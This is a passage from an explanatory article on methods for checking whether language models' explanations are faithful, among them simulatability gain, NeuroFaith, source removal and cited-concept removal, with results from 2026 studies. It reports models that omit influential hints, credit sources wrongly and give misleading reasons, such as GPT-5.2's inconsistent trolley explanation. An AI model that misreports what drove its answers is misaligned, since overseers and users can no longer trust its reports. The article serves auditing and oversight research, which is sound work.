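An auditor can also use the score to track how a model changes, by running two versions on the same prompts with the same stand-in, orders and similarity measure and comparing their average scores. Errors that both versions share largely cancel, but the comparison is less reliable if the versions use different tokenizers or if the developer trained only one of them on the score.

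A difference in averages shows that the relation between what drives the answers and what drives the explanations has changed, but it is poor evidence about the share of unfaithful explanations. If that share rose from 10% to 20%, the average of a score with a diagnosticity of 0.55 would fall by only about 0.018 standard deviations. Detecting this would take roughly 25,000 prompts per version if the scores were independent, or 5,000 if the versions' scores on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.8. A large drop on a few hundred prompts is therefore more likely to have another cause, such as longer explanations or a new habit of restating the question.

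Such a drop can still be worth investigating. If average agreement fell from 0.40 to 0.25 after an update, the auditor could report the drop with the settings, look at the prompts where agreement fell most, and ask the developer what changed.

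## Checks that test what the explanation says

An auditor who finds a drop in average agreement still doesn't know which explanations are false. The auditor can find out by treating each explanation as a set of claims and testing them. If a model writes "I set the professor's suggestion aside", it should give the same answer after the auditor deletes the suggestion. Agreement scores don't include this comparison. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute an explanation, since otherwise it would accept almost anything.

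### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related questions. In a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, Mayne and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants and explains that it doesn't consider gender. An observer would then expect the same decision for an identical applicant of another gender. The test works as follows:

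1. The model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter takes a second question from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both questions and the first answer, and predicts the answer to the second question.
4. The predictor tries again with the explanation in view.
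5. The first model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Let $A_0$ be the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, they close 6 of the remaining 20 points, so the NSG is 30%. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions worse.

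Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics, using five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5%, which corresponds to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. It averaged 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while the measured NSG was 35.6%.

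Between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. With the genders swapped, it swerved into the men. (The count appears to include every case in which all five predictors were wrong, so some of them might have been wrong without the explanation too.)

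This test avoids several weaknesses of agreement scores. It uses complete, realistic questions, so it needs no stand-in for missing words. It also distinguishes the two loan rules that have identical Shapley values, because the rules lead to different decisions once the applicant has paid off the debts.

The test also doesn't depend on misleading hints, which Mayne and colleagues say no longer work well on the newest models. Anthropic dropped its hint-based test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Dhoot and colleagues still changed many of GPT-5.5's answers by planting hints in metadata.

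### Why a helpful explanation can still be untrue

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it misdescribes how the model reached them. In the lobster example, the model might base its answer on how rarely two nouns appear together, while its explanation is that lobsters are marine animals. An observer who believes the explanation will predict that the model also rejects "Lobsters live in the desert", and will probably be right, because the false reason and the real one lead to the same answers on most questions.

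An experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that much of the measured gain is of this kind. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The substitutes had an average NSG of 28.0 to 33.2%, depending on the family, compared with 30.2 to 35.9% for the models' own explanations. About nine tenths of the benefit remained even though the explanation came from a model with no access to the process it was supposed to describe. The two models may have reasoned alike, so a substitute could be accurate by coincidence, but an explanation doesn't have to be a model's account of its own reasoning to achieve a high NSG.

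Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such evidence in a different test. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, each on data about itself and on the same kind of data about the other. A model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model did. The results don't strictly conflict, because the first test used free-text explanations and the second used yes-or-no predictions after training.

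Predictors can also do well by solving the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict a text classifier's labels from only the task description and the names of the classes. On several datasets the models were right more than 70% of the time. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would have scored 50%. When the researchers hid the class names to prevent the models from solving the task themselves, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that only revealed which name belonged to which class.

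NSG subtracts the predictor's accuracy without the explanation, which removes whatever the predictor could already do but not what it learns about the task from the explanation. If a model explains that high blood sugar indicates diabetes, a weak predictor may become better at diagnosing diabetes, and so better at predicting any competent model's answers.

NSG is also an average, which Mayne and colleagues say may not be enough where safety requires a worst-case guarantee. They tested models with no clear reason to hide how they decided. To check a particular explanation, an auditor would have to choose related questions that test its claims, including one without the suspected hint.

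### Looking for the named concept inside the model

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, check the claims against the model's internal states. Their method has three steps:

1. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, lists the concepts that the explanation presents as important.
2. An interpretability tool tests whether each concept is present in the internal states that led to the answer, or whether it affects the answer.
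3. The faithfulness score is the share of listed concepts that pass.

In one example from Bhan and colleagues, a model was asked for the father of the spouse of Carol Chomsky. It correctly answered William Chomsky, but explained that Carol Chomsky's husband was Morris Halle. Her husband was Noam Chomsky, the name the tool found in the model's internal states. Bhan and colleagues did not compute attributions for this case, but they point out that "father", "spouse", "Carol" and "Chomsky" could matter to both the answer and the explanation. Agreement would then be high even though the explanation names the wrong man.

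For two-step questions like this one, they decode the states with Patchscopes, which copies an internal state into a new prompt, "What is the following?", and has the model write a short description. An explanation passes if the intermediate person or thing it names appears in at least one description. The table shows the results for 3,000 questions, half of which each model had answered correctly.

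| Model | Explanations that pass, right answers | Explanations that pass, wrong answers | Correct intermediate found, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.4% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 55.0% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 68.8% | 60.2% | 64.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.1% | 32.6% | 52.9% |

A failure is hard to interpret because the explanation may be false, the model may have gone directly from the question to the answer, or Patchscopes may have missed the name. For 15.3% of Gemma-2-27B's right answers, the explanation gave the correct intermediate but Patchscopes didn't find it. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the model was reproducing the expected explanation without having reasoned that way, though a decoding failure would produce the same result. On a harder dataset, 72.8% of the explanations for right answers named the correct intermediate, and only 27.3% of the explanations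 passed. Concept extraction seems less of a problem, since using a different model for it gave scores that correlated at about 0.9 with the originals.

Finding a name doesn't show that the model used it, either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's internal states and asked it to predict whether particular edits would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

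Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether the concepts active inside a model affect its answer. They compared the concepts active when the model answered directly with those active when it answered after a chain of thought, then removed the shared concepts and recorded how far the answer's probability fell. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Overlap is a kind of agreement score, computed from the model's internals, and it is a weak indicator of what drove the answer. Some of the shared concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

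For classification tasks, NeuroFaith does test whether the model uses the concepts its explanation mentions. It represents a concept, such as "athletic competitions", as a direction in the model's internal states, gradually subtracts that direction, and checks whether the probability of the answer changes. (As printed, the formula counts concepts whose removal raises the probability, so the sign is presumably reversed.) On news articles that the models classified correctly, the average score was 54.6% for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 74.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The test needs a prepared list of concepts with labelled examples of each, so it can't check a reason that isn't on the list.

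Bhan and colleagues also compared NeuroFaith with agreement between gradient-based attributions. They gave the models hints about one of the two steps, or changed the second step, and tested whether explanations that passed each check revealed the models' errors and shortcuts better than explanations that failed it. NeuroFaith did better in four of six comparisons, but its advantage is uncertain because the comparisons used at most 352 questions and were reported without margins of error.

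### Removing a source and asking what the model relied on

A more direct check needs no access to internal states. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. They asked each model to end with a line naming the information it had relied on, or "none". Then they removed the information and asked the question four more times.

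The information counts as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once in the four runs without it. It counts as non-influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer, or gave it in at least three of the four runs anyway. They dropped the cases in between. Comparing these labels with the model's own statement gives two error rates:

- The omission rate is the share of influential pieces that the model doesn't name.
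- The false-attribution rate is the share of non-influential pieces that it does name. ("Attribution" here means naming a source, not a list of contributions.)

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the omission rate and the false-attribution rate. A model that always says "none" has rates of 100% and 0%, so it scores 0.50, the same as guessing.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Nine of them named only 1 to 31% of influential suggestions, including Claude Opus 5.5 at 10%. GPT-5 mini named 71% of influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference.

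Zhou and colleagues then used a method they call CREDIT to train four open models on the models' own responses, changing only the final line to match the measured influence. For Qwen3-8B, the omission rate fell from 100% to 14% and balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86, but the false-attribution rate also rose, from 1% to 14%. The other three models reached balanced accuracies of 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but still 0.50 in the final answer, which is the part users see.

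Part of this success is easy to achieve. Models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them, so a model could score 0.76 to 0.89 by naming the suggestion whenever its answer matches it. On the harder test, which covers only answers that match the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned more than to notice a match.

If suggestions decide 10% of answers and both error rates are 14%, the statement "none" lowers the probability that the suggestion decided the answer from 10% to about 1.8%. Under comparable assumptions, a passing CC-SHAP score lowered the probability of an unfaithful explanation only to 8.8%. But the statement covers only one source of influence, and the error rates hold only for similar cases. After training, Qwen3-8B was also much better at reporting the influence of metadata, which it had not trained on, but it hardly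 improved for notes in the system prompt. Training on users' suggestions alone made it worse at reporting the influence of search results, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

Repeated information is a problem for the removal test too. If two search results give the same wrong answer and either alone would have been enough, the test labels both non-influential. Zhou and colleagues also note that information can reinforce an answer without changing it.

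Planted hints test only causes that researchers choose beforehand. Karvonen and colleagues partly solve this problem with CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and tests 5 to 15 edits of the prompt to explain it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An investigation costs about one to two dollars. CHIVE can still miss a cause that none of its edits change.

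A model can also propose the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by rewriting the input so that their own decision would change. Anyone can check such an explanation by running the model on the new input. Larger models succeeded more often. Guiding the edits with rationales made them look more like human reasoning, but they changed the decision less often.

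### Right answers, repeated answers and shared answers

When none of these tests is available, people may rely on simpler signs that an explanation is sound, such as the answer being right, the model repeating it, or other models giving it too. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested these signs on 150 questions from a medical licensing exam. Six models answered each question and cited the clinical concepts behind the answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as causal.

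Only 23.3% of cited concepts passed. The pass rate was 21.2% when the answer was right and 39.8% when it was wrong, and it fell as models became more consistent in their answers (rank correlation −0.47). Pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped by 8.8%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach right answers through shortcuts and then give a plausible clinical explanation.

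Some of this has a less worrying explanation. An easy case may contain several clues that are each enough for the diagnosis, so removing one leaves the answer unchanged. An unsure model may change its answer after any edit, or with no edit at all. If it gives its usual answer in 70% of runs, two runs on the same question will differ at least 42% of the time. The score doesn't subtract these chance changes, so it tends to be higher for inconsistent models and for hard questions, where wrong answers are common.

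Much of the low overlap between models may come from differences in wording or in which few concepts a model happens to list. Even when the same model answered a question repeatedly, the concepts it cited overlapped by only 3 to 14% between runs.

The main warning still holds, because none of the three signs tests the stated reason. Two models can agree on a diagnosis because they learned the same shortcut, and a shortcut can also make one model repeat its diagnosis every time. Bolla and colleagues recommend their measures for screening, not certification, and stress that removing words tests how the output responds but doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the model.

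### Choosing a check

The right check depends on the claim and the auditor's access. Removing the source is the best test of whether a hint decided an answer. Checking a claim about an unstated intermediate step, such as the name of Carol Chomsky's husband, may require looking inside the model. The table also includes Causal Faithfulness, the agreement score based on activation patching.

| Method | What it observes | Access it needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
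|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Probabilities of the answer and explanation as prompt words go missing | Token probabilities and many runs | An explanation that depends on different prompt words than the answer | A false denial that mentions the real cause |
| Causal Faithfulness | Effects of copying internal states between two prompts | Internal states, and a matched prompt | An explanation that depends on different words or layers | A false denial, or a cause that nobody swapped |
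| Normalized simulatability gain | Answers to related questions, and another model's predictions of them | Ordinary questions and answers | A stated reason that leads to wrong predictions | A false reason that predicts well |
| NeuroFaith | Whether named concepts are present in internal states or affect the answer | Internal states, and a decoding tool or labelled concepts | A named step or concept that the model didn't use | An omitted reason, or a concept that is present but unused |
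| Removing a source | Answers with and without one piece of information | The ability to edit the prompt and rerun the model | A source that the model hides or wrongly credits | Sources that back each other up, or one that nobody removes |
| Removing cited concepts | Answers after deleting each concept the explanation cites | The ability to edit the prompt and rerun the model | A cited fact that makes no difference | An omitted reason, or chance changes that look like effects |
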